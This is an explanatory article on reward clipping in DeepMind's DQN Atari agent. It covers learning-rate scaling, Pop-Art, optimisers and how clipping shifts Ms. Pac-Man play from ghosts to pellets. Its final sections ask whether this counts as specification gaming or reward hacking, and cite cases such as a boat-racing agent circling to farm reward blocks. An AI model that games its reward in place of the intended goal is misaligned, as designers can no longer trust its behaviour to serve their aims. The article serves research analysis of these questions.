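# Reward clipping in DQN and how it changed the way Atari agents play

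## How DQN learned Atari games and what it clipped

Reward clipping simplifies the rewards on which a game-playing program trains. Every positive reward becomes +1, every negative reward becomes −1, and zero stays zero. The practice is best known from DQN (deep Q-network), an agent that the AI company DeepMind built to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. DQN learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Its rewards came from the game's score and were clipped during training, but DeepMind judged the trained agent on the raw score, the points the game itself awards. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost can be worth 1,600, but DQN received +1 for either during training.

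DeepMind's researchers first trained the agent on seven games, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). They then trained a larger version on 49 games, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015). They trained a new network for each game but kept the network design, the learning procedure and all the settings the same.

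### From score to reward

DQN played Atari games through *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), an interface built around an emulator of the Atari console. A learning program sends joystick movements to the interface and gets back screen images, 60 per second of play. The 18 available actions are the nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. The interface also turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem by supplying a reward, typically the change in score from one frame to the next. Eating a 10-point pellet gives a reward of 10 on that frame, and the reward is zero when the score doesn't change.

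These rewards vary widely in size. A beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues recruited for comparison averaged 6,087 points on H.E.R.O. and −2 on Boxing.

DQN chooses an action once every four frames, or 15 times per second, and the emulator repeats that action until the next choice. This is called frame skip, and each block of four frames counts as one step. Running the emulator takes far less computation than running the network, so the agent can play roughly four times as many games with the same computation. Skipping four frames is a convention. Bellemare and colleagues had used five, and in 2013 Mnih and colleagues used three for Space Invaders because at four the blinking lasers disappeared from the images the network received.

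### Action values and the learning target

DQN's network takes in the last four processed screen images and puts out one number for each available action. That number is an action value, written Q(s, a): an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less. If r₀ is the reward on this step, r₁ the reward on the next and so on, the total is

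R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in DQN. A reward 69 steps away, or about 4.6 seconds of play, counts for half as much as the same reward now. At ten seconds the weight is down to 22%.

Nobody can supply the correct action values in advance, so the network learns from its own estimates. After each step there is a reward r and a new situation s′, and the target for the old estimate is

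y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

with the maximum taken over the actions a′ available in s′. If the episode ends on that step, y is simply r. The gap between target and estimate, y − Q(s, a), is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, and training changes the network's weights to shrink it. Two devices keep this circular procedure stable. The agent stores its last million steps and trains on random samples from that memory, a technique called experience replay. And an older copy of the network, refreshed only periodically, calculates the targets, so that they do not shift with every update.

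In a Pong example from Mnih and colleagues, all actions have a value of around 0.7 as the ball approaches DQN's paddle. A moment later, the paddle has to go up. The value of "up" stays high, but the value of "down" falls to −0.9 because moving down would now miss the ball and lose a point. Pong awards only one point at a time, so clipping doesn't change its rewards, though it does change those in most other games.

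### The clipping rule

In symbols, the rule is

clip(r) = +1 if r > 0
clip(r) = 0 if r = 0
clip(r) = −1 if r < 0

and the clipped reward takes the place of r in the learning target. What DQN learns to maximise is therefore the clipped return, the discounted sum of these ones, zeros and minus ones.

The two papers word the rule differently. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues wrote that they "fixed" all positive rewards to be 1 and all negative rewards to be −1. The Methods section of the 2015 paper has Mnih and colleagues clipping positive rewards "at 1" and negative rewards at −1, with zeros unchanged. Strictly, these are two rules. The first looks only at the sign of the reward. The second puts a ceiling and a floor on it:

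bound(r) = max(−1, min(1, r))

A reward of 0.5 would become 1 under the first rule and stay 0.5 under the second. The rules give the same result for whole numbers, because the second rule also turns every positive whole number into 1 and every negative one into −1, and leaves zero unchanged. Atari rewards are whole numbers. The Arcade Learning Environment's source code, a copy of which ships with the software package *ale-sys 0.1.2*, declares the reward as an integer type. The rules still agree if a program adds up the rewards from several frames before clipping, because sums of whole numbers are also whole numbers.

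Mnih and colleagues attributed the small scale of the network's predicted action values to reward clipping. In their plots for Space Invaders and Seaquest, the axes for average score run to 2,200 and 6,000, while the axes for average predicted action value run to about 10.

### Where the clipping happens

Neither paper makes clear whether DQN clips each frame's reward or the total for the four-frame step. The order can change the reward the agent receives. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man eats a 10-point pellet on the first frame of a step and a 1,600-point ghost on the third. Clipping each frame's reward and then adding gives +2, while adding first gives 1,610, which clips to +1, the same reward as for the pellet alone.

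DeepMind's released program, *DQN 3.0*, clips once per step. The function that receives the step's reward applies the ceiling and floor before doing anything else, so no step can be worth more than +1. A separate package, AleWrap, handles the repeated frames and returns one reward per step. That reward is almost certainly the sum over the four frames, because the evaluation routine adds up the same rewards to get the game's score, and the score would be missing points if AleWrap dropped the rewards from skipped frames.

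In Stable-Baselines3, a later open-source library of reinforcement learning agents, the frame-skipping routine sums the rewards from the repeated frames, and a separate routine reduces a reward to its sign. The library's *Atari Wrappers* documentation still lists a frame skip of four and clipping to −1, 0 or 1 as the defaults.

Because DQN sums rewards over four frames before clipping them, gains and losses in the same step can cancel. If the agent wins a point and loses a point within those frames, DQN trains on a reward of zero, as it would if no one had scored.

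*DQN 3.0* also stores the clipped reward in its replay memory and discards the original number of points. The program may draw a stored step several times before a newer one overwrites it, a million steps or about 18 hours of play later. The same code has an option to divide each reward by the largest one so far, which would preserve the rewards' proportions. DeepMind's run scripts turn this option on, but it has no effect because the code clips the rewards first. The largest recorded reward starts at 1 and never exceeds it, so the program always divides by 1.

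### Error clipping is a different device

Reward clipping is easy to confuse with error clipping, which the 2015 agent also used. Mnih and colleagues found it helpful to limit the TD error, y − Q(s, a), to between −1 and 1. They did not describe this step in their 2013 paper.

Error clipping limits the size of each update, while reward clipping changes the value the estimate moves toward. Suppose the agent eats a 1,600-point ghost when the network's estimate for that action is 3 and the discounted value of what follows is 5. With error clipping alone, the target is 1,605 and the error is 1,602, which error clipping reduces to 1. The estimate rises slowly, but given enough repetitions it will reach 1,605. With reward clipping as well, the reward becomes 1 and the target is 6. The error is 3, which is also reduced to 1, so the first update is the same, but the estimate stops rising at 6.

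Error clipping also has some effect on the values an agent learns. Mnih and colleagues pointed out that it amounts to penalising large errors by their absolute size instead of their square. A squared penalty draws an estimate towards the average outcome, while an absolute one draws it towards the median, so error clipping somewhat reduces the influence of a rare, very large reward but does not come close to making it equal to a pellet.

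The Methods section loosely describes this step as clipping "the squared error". Taken literally, this would make the penalty flat beyond the cap, and the network would learn nothing from its biggest mistakes. *DQN 3.0* instead clips the TD error itself. It calculates this error from the already clipped reward, limits it to between −1 and 1, and uses the result as the size of the correction. Reward clipping and error clipping are separate settings in the run scripts, so a researcher can switch off either one alone.

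### Clipped in training, scored in full

DQN clipped rewards only during training. To evaluate a finished agent, Mnih and colleagues had it play each game 30 times, for up to five minutes each time, with a random action on 5% of steps, and counted the points the game awarded. The *DQN 3.0* code matches this description. During evaluation, it stops updating the network and adds up the emulator's unclipped rewards.

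The program uses the raw score only to help choose between snapshots of an agent, not to update their weights. Every 250,000 training steps, it pauses for an evaluation and keeps a copy of whichever network has the highest average raw score so far.

In the 2015 paper, Mnih and colleagues listed the game-specific score "(with no modification)" among the prior knowledge that DQN relied on. The emulator did deliver unmodified scores, and the evaluation counted them, but the network learned from clipped rewards. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, a post announcing the work to a general audience, also listed the game score among DQN's inputs and did not mention clipping.

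To compare games with such different scoring, Mnih and colleagues put the raw scores on a common scale, the human-normalised score:

100 × (agent's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score)

On this scale, random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%. The tester had practised each game for about two hours and played with the sound off. In the 2013 results, DQN averaged 168 on Breakout, compared with 1.2 for random play and 31 for an expert human, which puts it at about 560%. On Seaquest it averaged 1,705, compared with 110 for random play and 28,010 for the human, or about 6%. In the 2015 experiments, DQN passed 75% on 29 of the 49 games and beat the best earlier learning methods on 43. Ms. Pac-Man was its sixth-weakest game.

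All of these are raw scores, but the agents trained on a different objective. Clipping is only one reason for the mismatch. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that agents train on discounted rewards while researchers report undiscounted totals, in which early and late points count equally. In games with a life counter, DQN's training also treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode. Losing a life then carried no negative reward, but it cut off all the reward that might have followed. When a clipped agent plays oddly, there are at least these two other possible causes to rule out.

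### The warning in the original papers

In both papers, DeepMind's researchers defend clipping because it lets them use one learning rate across many games, but they concede that it could affect the agent's performance, since the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude". Castro describes the problem as one of hidden information, because rewards of 1 and 1,000 look the same to the agent even when they come from very different situations in the game. The network can still learn to tell a ghost from a pellet by sight, but it gets the same clipped reward for each, so it can't learn from the rewards that the ghost is worth more.

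Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping could affect DQN's performance, but they did not test this. In their 2015 experiments, they switched off the replay memory, removed the separate target network, and replaced the deep network with a linear one, but they published no matching run without clipping. Without that comparison, a low score on a game with both large and small rewards is weak evidence against clipping. Recorded observations of changed play came later, from other agents, including Double DQN, a 2016 variant.

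## Why clipping made one learning rate workable

Clipping rewards made it easier to use one learning rate for many games because, as Mnih and colleagues wrote in 2013, it "limits the scale of the error derivatives". The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's weights. If it is too large, updates overshoot and can destroy what the network has learned, and if it is too small, the agent learns little in the time available. In 2015 DQN used the same rate, 0.00025, for Pong, where points are scored one at a time, and Ms. Pac-Man, where a single ghost can be worth 1,600 points.

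### How larger rewards produce larger updates

Training reduces the square of the TD error, δ = y − Q(s, a). If the target y stays fixed and the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent changes a weight w by

Δw = α δ ∂Q/∂w

where α is the learning rate and ∂Q/∂w measures how strongly the estimate responds to that weight. An error of 200 therefore produces an update 200 times as large as an error of 1.

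Multiplying every reward in a game by a positive number c doesn't change the best way to play, but it makes the true action values c times as large. The rewards in the learning targets scale immediately, and the network's estimates follow as it learns, so the TD errors also end up about c times as large.

The effect differs between layers of the network. DQN's last layer is linear. It takes a list of numbers h, the features that the lower layers have computed from the screen, and combines them into an action value:

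Q = w·h + b

The updates for the last layer's weights w and for a weight θ in a lower layer are

Δw = α δ h
Δθ = α δ (w · ∂h/∂θ)

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, worked out how each depends on the size of the targets. Last-layer updates grow by a factor of c, which is appropriate because those weights have to become c times as large. But the lower-layer formula contains both δ and w, and both have grown by c, so these updates grow by c². There is no good reason for them to grow at all, since the features can stay the same size while the last layer converts them into points. With rewards 10 times as large, the lower layers receive updates 100 times as large. With rewards 1,000 times as large, the factor is a million.

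Dividing the learning rate by c² would bring the lower layers back to normal but make the last layer learn c² times more slowly. So with plain gradient descent, large rewards are awkward even if a researcher tunes the learning rate for each game.

### Clipped returns have the same limits in every game

A clipped reward is never more than 1, so the clipped return can't exceed

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

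By the same sum, the discounted return can't fall below −100. Both limits hold in every game, whatever its scoring system. In *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Thangarajah (2021) say the benefit of clipping in DQN is that it constrains the size of the training targets, which makes it easier to find a step size that works across all the games.

An agent would have to score on every step, 15 times per second, to reach a clipped return of 100. An agent that scores on every tenth step has an average clipped return of about 10, which is consistent with the axes of DeepMind's plots for Space Invaders and Seaquest.

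With raw rewards, the limit is 100 times the largest reward, or 160,000 if the largest reward is 1,600 points for a ghost. No real play comes close to this, but typical values still differ greatly between games. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, tracked the average raw return an agent was learning to predict. It passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never went above 15 in Bowling. It also changed by several orders of magnitude during training in Crazy Climber and Q*bert, so a learning rate that suited one of these games at the start could be badly wrong later.

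### Why error clipping alone falls short

The 2015 agent's error clipping also limits the size of each update, so reward clipping might seem unnecessary.

Capping the error at 1 makes large values slow to learn, because an update moves the estimate by the same amount whether the estimate is 2 points too low or 2,000. Suppose each update moves an estimate by 1% of the error, and the estimate starts at zero with a fixed target. Without a cap, it covers 90% of the distance in about 230 updates, whether the target is 5 or 5,000. With the cap, it can rise by at most 0.01 per update, so covering 90% of the distance takes about 470 updates for a target of 5 and 450,000 for a target of 5,000. A learning rate 1,000 times as high would make up for the cap when the target is 5,000. But with a target of 5, the estimate would keep overshooting, because each update could move it by up to ten times the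 remaining error.

Capping every error at 1 also doesn't stop the lower layers' updates from growing in proportion to c. Those updates depend on the last layer's weights as well as the error, and the weights still have to grow with the rewards.

### Pop-Art, an alternative that keeps raw rewards

van Hasselt and colleagues designed a replacement for clipping, which they named Pop-Art, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the raw learning targets and trains the network on (y − μ)/σ, a number of similar size in every game. To get an action value in points, it multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ. Whenever μ and σ change, it adjusts the last layer's weights to compensate, so that the estimates in points stay exactly as they were. The agent still learns from the real proportions between rewards,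 and a 1,600-point ghost counts for as much as 160 ten-point pellets.

Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that, for plain gradient descent, Pop-Art is equivalent to dividing the lower layers' updates by σ² and leaving the last layer's updates unchanged, which removes exactly the unwanted c². In their Atari experiments, they updated the running statistics at a rate of 0.0001. Another of their proofs implies that this rate keeps every rescaled target between −100 and 100. Clipped returns have the same limits, though most rescaled targets are far smaller.

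"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" first tested Pop-Art on a toy problem in which a small network had to convert binary numbers into their values. The numbers ranged from 0 to 1,023, except that every thousandth example was 65,535. Plain gradient descent worked best with a learning rate of about 0.0003, which was low enough to keep the rare large target from disrupting the network, but its error hardly fell between those targets. Pop-Art could use a rate ten times as high and did much better. A few large targets can therefore slow learning about all the small ones, which is a risk in any game with occasional large rewards.

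### Gradient sizes on 57 Atari games

van Hasselt and colleagues then trained Double DQN on 57 Atari games in three versions: with clipping, with raw rewards, and with raw rewards plus Pop-Art. During training they recorded the gradient norm, a single number for the overall size of the gradient across all the network's weights. They took each game's median over the run and measured the range that covered 95% of the games.

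With raw rewards, the median gradient norms for different Atari games spanned more than six orders of magnitude. They spanned almost four with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art, from roughly 1 to 20. "Learning values across many orders of magnitude" concludes that without clipping or Pop-Art, no single step size could suit all the games, because updates would be far too small on some and far too large on others.

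The raw-reward version used neither reward clipping nor error clipping. Some of the widening from four orders of magnitude to six must come from removing the cap on errors, which would have limited the gradients in high-scoring games. How much is unclear, because the experiment didn't test raw rewards with error clipping.

Even with clipping, gradient sizes still varied widely between games. Hessel and colleagues point out that the size of returns depends on how large rewards are, how often they arrive, and how well the agent currently plays. Clipping evens out only the size of each reward. If a game pays +1 on every fifth step, the average clipped return is about 20. If it pays +1 on every 500th step, the average is 0.2. Under the c² rule, this hundredfold difference would make the lower layers' gradients differ by a factor of 10,000. Differences in reward frequency could therefore account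 for the whole range that remained, although van Hasselt and colleagues did not test this.

### How the optimiser rescales gradients

DQN learned to play many games well with one learning rate even though clipping left gradients of such different sizes. Part of the explanation is that DQN did not use plain gradient descent. It used an optimiser called RMSProp, which rescales the gradient before changing the weights. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, an account of rebuilding the agent, report that the version in DeepMind's code amounts to

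Δw = −α g / √(v − m² + ε)

where g is the gradient of the loss for one weight, m is a running average of recent values of g, v is a running average of g², and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all of a weight's gradients become 1,000 times as large, the square root soon does too, and the change in the weight is about the same as before. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, lists a decay of 0.95 for DQN's averages, which means they mostly reflect the last 20 or so updates.

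The derived factor of c² is correct for the gradient, but RMSProp removes much of it before updating the weights. The networks' weight changes therefore differed less from game to game than their gradient norms suggest.

This kind of rescaling applies to every layer, which is a drawback for the last one. Its weights still have to become c times as large, but their updates are no larger than before. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguished Pop-Art from optimisers such as RMSProp on this point, because Pop-Art lets the last layer adapt to the scale of the targets. The table shows how the size of updates changes in each case when all rewards become c times as large.

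| Method | Last layer | Lower layers |
|---|---|---|
| Change that would suit learning | × c | none |
| Plain gradient descent | × c | × c² |
| Error clipping, for errors beyond the cap | none | × c |
| RMSProp or Adam, if ε is negligible | none | none |
| Pop-Art with plain gradient descent | × c | none |

Reward clipping avoids the question, because the clipped rewards are the same whatever c is.

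### Adam in a later agent

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on optimisers in *Return-based Scaling* (2021). They trained a later DeepMind agent, based on R2D2, on 57 Atari games with raw rewards. They used a learning rate of 0.0002 throughout, without error clipping or a limit on the gradient. The agent's average loss was below 0.01 on a few games and above 10,000 on a few others. Because the loss is a squared error, this million-fold range corresponds to errors that differ by a factor of about 1,000.

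Schaul and colleagues had developed a method for bringing errors to a common scale, but adding it made no meaningful difference to this agent's scores. They credit this mainly to Adam, an optimiser that, like RMSProp, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. In data from 12 games, losses above about 1 all led to weight changes of roughly the same size. Smaller losses led to smaller changes, because the constant ε then makes up most of the divisor. Those runs used an ε of 0.001, but the agent's listed setting was 0.000001, which should let Adam even out the updates for much smaller losses too.

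When Schaul and colleagues replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, the agent played about as well as a random one at every learning rate they tried. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) also suggests that the need to limit large errors depends on the optimiser. On 60 Atari games, DQN with Adam and squared error did far better than DQN with RMSProp and the Huber loss, which treats large errors much as error clipping does. With RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to do better than squared error.

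Adam does not completely cancel the scale of rewards. *After Cooperation Is Learned* (2026), a study of agents that learn alongside one another, notes that exact cancellation requires every gradient in the training history to grow by the same factor. Multiplying the rewards doesn't do this, because the error also contains the network's own estimates, which start out the same size however large the game's rewards are.

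Adam also can't separate several tasks that share the same weights. When Schaul and colleagues had one network learn ten sets of values, with different discount factors and with both raw and clipped rewards, their scaling method helped a great deal. Hessel and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained a single network on all 57 games. Its median human-normalised score was 59.7% with clipping and 0.3% without, even though an automatic search adjusted the learning rate during training. DQN's task was easier in this respect because it used a separate network for each game.

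### Was clipping necessary?

Mnih and colleagues said only that clipping made it easier to share a learning rate across games, and the evidence supports that. But an agent can learn many Atari games with one learning rate without clipping or explicitly rescaling its rewards, as Schaul and colleagues' agent did with Adam.

It is less certain whether DeepMind could have left out clipping in 2015. The later agent had a different network with a form of memory, learned from rewards several steps ahead, and trained on about a billion frames per game, compared with 200 million for DQN. Its optimiser also averaged squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 updates, while DQN's averaged them over about 20. Van Hasselt and colleagues' raw-reward Double DQN was much closer to the original. They found it hard to tune, but they had also removed error clipping. A fair test would be to train the 2015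 agent on raw rewards at a range of learning rates, with its original optimiser and error clipping.

Unlike Adam and Pop-Art, clipping also evens out rewards within a single game. Dann and Thangarajah showed why this can matter with a game they called Ponglantis, which begins as Pong and switches to another Atari game, Atlantis, once the player has scored 10 points. Rewards in Atlantis are about 1,000 times as large. An agent with Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase. Dann and Thangarajah argue that this was probably because the first large rewards made Pop-Art divide all targets by a large number, which left almost no learning signal from Pong, and the agent had to play Pong well to reach Atlantis. A clipped agent would receive +1 for scoring in either phase. They expect such agents to have less of this problem, though both agents in this test learned from raw rewards.

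## What clipped rewards ask the agent to maximise

An agent that learns from clipped rewards learns to score often, however few points each score brings. Because Atari rewards are whole numbers, the clipped return without discounting is simply

N₊ − N₋

where N₊ is the number of steps on which the agent gained points and N₋ the number on which it lost them. Discounting gives earlier steps more weight but still ignores the number of points.

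The raw score also depends on size:

N₊ × (average gain) − N₋ × (average loss)

Clipping removes both averages. Van Hasselt and colleagues write that the agent then optimises the "frequency of rewards, rather than their sum", which they consider a good heuristic for Atari but not for other domains. The formula suggests that the heuristic should work when the average gain stays about the same however the agent plays, because the way to raise the score is then to score more often.

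The heuristic is exact in Pong, where clipping changes nothing. It is also exact in any game whose non-zero rewards all have the same size, k, because the raw return is then k times the clipped return and both rank policies (rules for choosing actions) in the same order.

When rewards differ in size, clipping can change which option looks better. Suppose an agent can have either a 10-point reward on step 10 or a 1,600-point reward on step 11. With a discount factor of 0.99, the clipped rewards are worth 0.904 and 0.895, so an agent maximising them should take the 10 points. Clipping can also make a losing action look worth taking. An action that wins 1 point 60% of the time and otherwise loses 100 has an average clipped reward of 0.2, but it loses 39.4 points on average. In Bowling and Skiing, clipping removes information central to the task, because the size of the reward measures how well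 the agent did.

### Pellets and ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man

Atari's manual for *Ms. Pac-Man* lists 10 points for a pellet and 50 for an energy pill, which turns the ghosts blue and lets Ms. Pac-Man eat them for a short time. The first ghost she eats after each pill is worth 200 points, the second 400, the third 800 and the fourth 1,600. Van Hasselt and colleagues gave different values in 2016, 25 for a pellet and at least 100 for a ghost. *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018) has the same values as the manual.

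Each maze has about 150 pellets and four energy pills, according to the player's guide *Beat It! Ms. Pac-Man*. The pellets are worth about 1,500 points in total, less than the fourth ghost alone. A player who caught all four ghosts on every pill would earn 12,000 points from ghosts and about 1,700 from pellets and pills. Excluding bonus fruit, ghosts would account for about 88% of the points but only 16 of about 170 scoring events, or 9%.

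The agent could follow either of two plans, each lasting 40 steps, or about 2.7 seconds of play. In plan A, it eats a pellet every four steps. In plan B, it catches the four ghosts on steps 10, 20, 30 and 40. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, plan A's clipped return is 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + … + 0.99⁴⁰, or about 8.07.

| | Plan A: ten pellets | Plan B: four ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Points scored | 100 | 3,000 |
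| Discounted raw return | 81 | 2,170 |
| Scoring events | 10 | 4 |
| Discounted clipped return | 8.07 | 3.13 |

If these were the only options, an agent that had learned perfectly from clipped rewards would choose plan A and give up 2,900 points.

### Why equal rewards don't fully explain avoiding ghosts

Clipping makes eating a ghost worth the same as eating a pellet, so an agent with no preference between them should eat whichever is easier to reach. Van Hasselt and Hessel write that clipping removes any apparent difference between the two and that this results in agents that eat only pellets, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

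The worked example favours pellets partly because it makes ghosts slower to reach and partly because it stops after 40 steps, when the pellets that plan B passes up are still in the maze. Suppose one agent catches the four ghosts first and then eats all 150 pellets, while another eats the pellets first and finds that the ghosts have recovered. Without discounting, the first agent has a clipped return of 154 and the second has 150, so clipped rewards now favour chasing the ghosts first.

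Discounting reverses this again. The chase delays 150 pellets by 40 steps, which reduces the discounted value of each by a third. If the agents eat a pellet every four steps, the clipped return is about 19.4 for ghosts first and 24.3 for pellets first. With only ten pellets left and no rewards after them, ghosts first would have the higher return, 8.53 compared with 8.07. But clearing a maze brings a new one full of pellets, so there are nearly always more pellets for the chase to delay.

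There is a simple rule for when a chase pays. Suppose pellets keep coming, one every g steps, and catching a ghost takes d steps, after which the agent goes back to the pellets. With V for the clipped return from pellets alone,

V = γᵍ / (1 − γᵍ)
return with the chase = γᵈ(1 + V) = γᵈ / (1 − γᵍ)

With clipped rewards and any discount factor below 1, the second return is larger exactly when d is smaller than g, so a ghost is worth chasing only if the agent can reach it sooner than its next pellet. With a pellet every four steps, that means fewer than four steps. With raw rewards, the agent could spend up to 59 steps, about four seconds, on a 200-point ghost and up to 201 steps on a 1,600-point one.

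An agent trained on clipped rewards should therefore eat ghosts that come close but not go far out of its way for them. It should be more likely to chase them late in a maze, when the remaining pellets are far apart.

Danger makes chasing even less attractive. Blue ghosts soon turn back to their original colours, and the ones Ms. Pac-Man has eaten come back to life in the middle of the maze. In DQN's training, losing a life ended the episode, so the agent could earn no further reward. Eating one pellet every four steps gives a clipped return of about 24.4. An agent expecting that return should accept at most a 4% risk of death for a ghost worth +1. With raw rewards, the same pellets are worth 244 points, and a 200-point ghost would justify a risk of 82%. These figures ignore the time the chase takes and assume that pellets are the only future reward the agent would lose by dying.

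Ghosts are edible only for a short time, so the agent can't clear the pellets first and come back for the ghosts later. It has to either chase them while they are edible, which delays the pellets and puts it in danger, or give them up. The time limit would not discourage the agent by itself, because without discounting or danger, a failed chase would not reduce the agent's total reward.

A time limit also makes preparation valuable. The manual advises players to wait near an energy pill, lure the ghosts closer, and then eat it. If an agent would otherwise eat a pellet every four steps, standing still for 20 steps lowers its clipped return by about 4.4, while eating four ghosts at +1 each adds at most 4. With raw rewards, waiting lowers the return by about 44 points but could help the agent score 3,000.

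### Castro's description: partly hidden rewards

Clipping hides the size of rewards. Castro calls this aliasing, which means that different things produce the same signal. He concludes that clipping leaves the rewards "partially observable".

In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the agent sees the full state of its environment, which contains everything relevant to what happens next. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent gets only incomplete observations and has to infer the rest. Castro argues that Atari games, as researchers use them, are partially observable even without clipping, because a few recent frames don't reveal the full state of the game. Clipping also hides information about the rewards from the agent.

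An agent can sometimes recover hidden information about the state by remembering more. In Pong, for example, it can tell which way the ball is moving by comparing several frames. Memory doesn't recover the size of a clipped reward in the same way, because the agent receives +1 every time it eats a ghost. Ms. Pac-Man displays the running score at the bottom of the screen, so the images may contain the missing information. But DQN trains its network to predict clipped returns, and nothing in that training gives an action extra value for raising the displayed score by 1,600 instead of 10.

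Van Hasselt and Hessel say instead that clipping "changes the goal of the agent". In their account, the agent has complete information about a different goal, whereas in Castro's it has incomplete information about the same goal, the raw score. The learning rule is the same either way, but van Hasselt and Hessel's account fits DQN better. An agent trying to maximise a partly hidden score would look for other evidence of how much each event was worth, but DQN does not estimate the original points and treats +1 as the whole reward.

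### Is this specification gaming?

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Researchers also call this reward hacking, although definitions of that term vary. If the intended outcome in Ms. Pac-Man is a high score, an agent that passes up valuable ghosts to maximise its clipped return seems to be an example of specification gaming.

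An agent trained on clipped rewards maximises exactly the reward it was given, as agents do in specification gaming generally. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to how designers specify the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. In one of their examples, designers wanted an agent to finish a boat race quickly and gave it extra rewards for hitting green blocks along the course. The best policy was then to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. DeepMind's researchers also changed the reward to make learning easier when they clipped it, and this too can change which policy is best.

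Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding a reward of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ assigns a number to each situation, doesn't change the best policy. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses this result to explain how extra rewards can speed up learning without changing its goal. Over a whole game, the added rewards cancel except for a term that depends on the starting situation, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Clipping can change different policies' returns by different amounts. If the game ended after the 40 steps in the worked example, clipping would take about 73 off plan A's return and 2,167 off plan B's.

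The worked example also fits a formal definition of hackability. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. One of its examples is close to clipping. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with true values of 1, 1.5 and 3, but its designers set all three rewards to 1. The robot then prefers cleaning the attic and the bedroom to cleaning only the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more than both combined. If the true values were 1, 1.5 and 2, equal rewards would never reverse a ranking, because any two rooms would be worth more than any one. Ms. Pac-Man is far from meeting this condition, since a single ghost can be worth 160 pellets.

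But Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any two reward functions are hackable if the agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions partly at random. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one function values every policy the same. Hackability therefore shows only that training on clipped rewards could lower the raw score.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when agents train on flawed rewards. They note that designers use a substitute reward when it is easier to measure or easier to optimise than the true one. DeepMind already had the Atari score, so it clipped rewards to make optimisation easier. Clipping resembles what Pan and colleagues call misweighting, where the substitute covers the same things as the true reward but changes their relative importance. They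 built four misweighted rewards and five with other flaws. As agents became more capable, the true reward dropped for one of the four misweighted rewards and four of the other five, mainly in tests that varied the size of the network. In a separate test on the Atari game Riverraid, longer training on a misweighted reward eventually lowered the true reward. These few cases are only weak evidence that misweighting is milder than the other flaws.

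*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a stricter definition of reward hacking, based on a reference way of behaving called the base policy. The substitute reward must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs only if optimising the substitute leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy earns.

Clipped rewards pass the first part of this test whenever the base policy scores on some steps and not on others. The clipped reward times the raw reward equals |r|, the size of the raw reward. The average of |r| is then always greater than the product of the two rewards' separate averages, so the two rewards are positively correlated.

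Random play is a natural base policy for DQN because the agent chose all its actions at random at the start of training, and Mnih and colleagues gradually reduced the random share to 10%. DQN finished far above random play on the 29 games where it passed 75% of the human score, so those results would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. If the human tester were the base policy instead, any agent that scored below the tester could count as hacking, even if it simply played badly.

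Another argument against the label is that the agent found no loophole. Eating pellets is an ordinary part of Ms. Pac-Man, and DeepMind's researchers had warned that clipping might affect play. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. They distinguish agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment. A clipped agent does not break those constraints, but it could game a training signal without surprising anyone. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* presents a deliberately designed gap between training reward and true objective as specification gaming. Knowing the gap in advance makes it possible to measure the effect of a remedy exactly.

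It can also be sensible to train an agent on something other than the desired result. Microsoft Research, in a blog post about Ms. Pac-Man, distinguishes the performance objective, which describes the behaviour designers want, from the training objective, which provides the feedback for learning. A reward that closely matches the performance objective may make learning slow or unstable, while a quite different one may lead to good performance. Microsoft's researchers divided the game's reward among about 160 learning agents per maze, including one for each pellet and one for each ghost, and combined their preferences to choose each move. A version of this system with a form of memory added reached the maximum possible score of 999,990.

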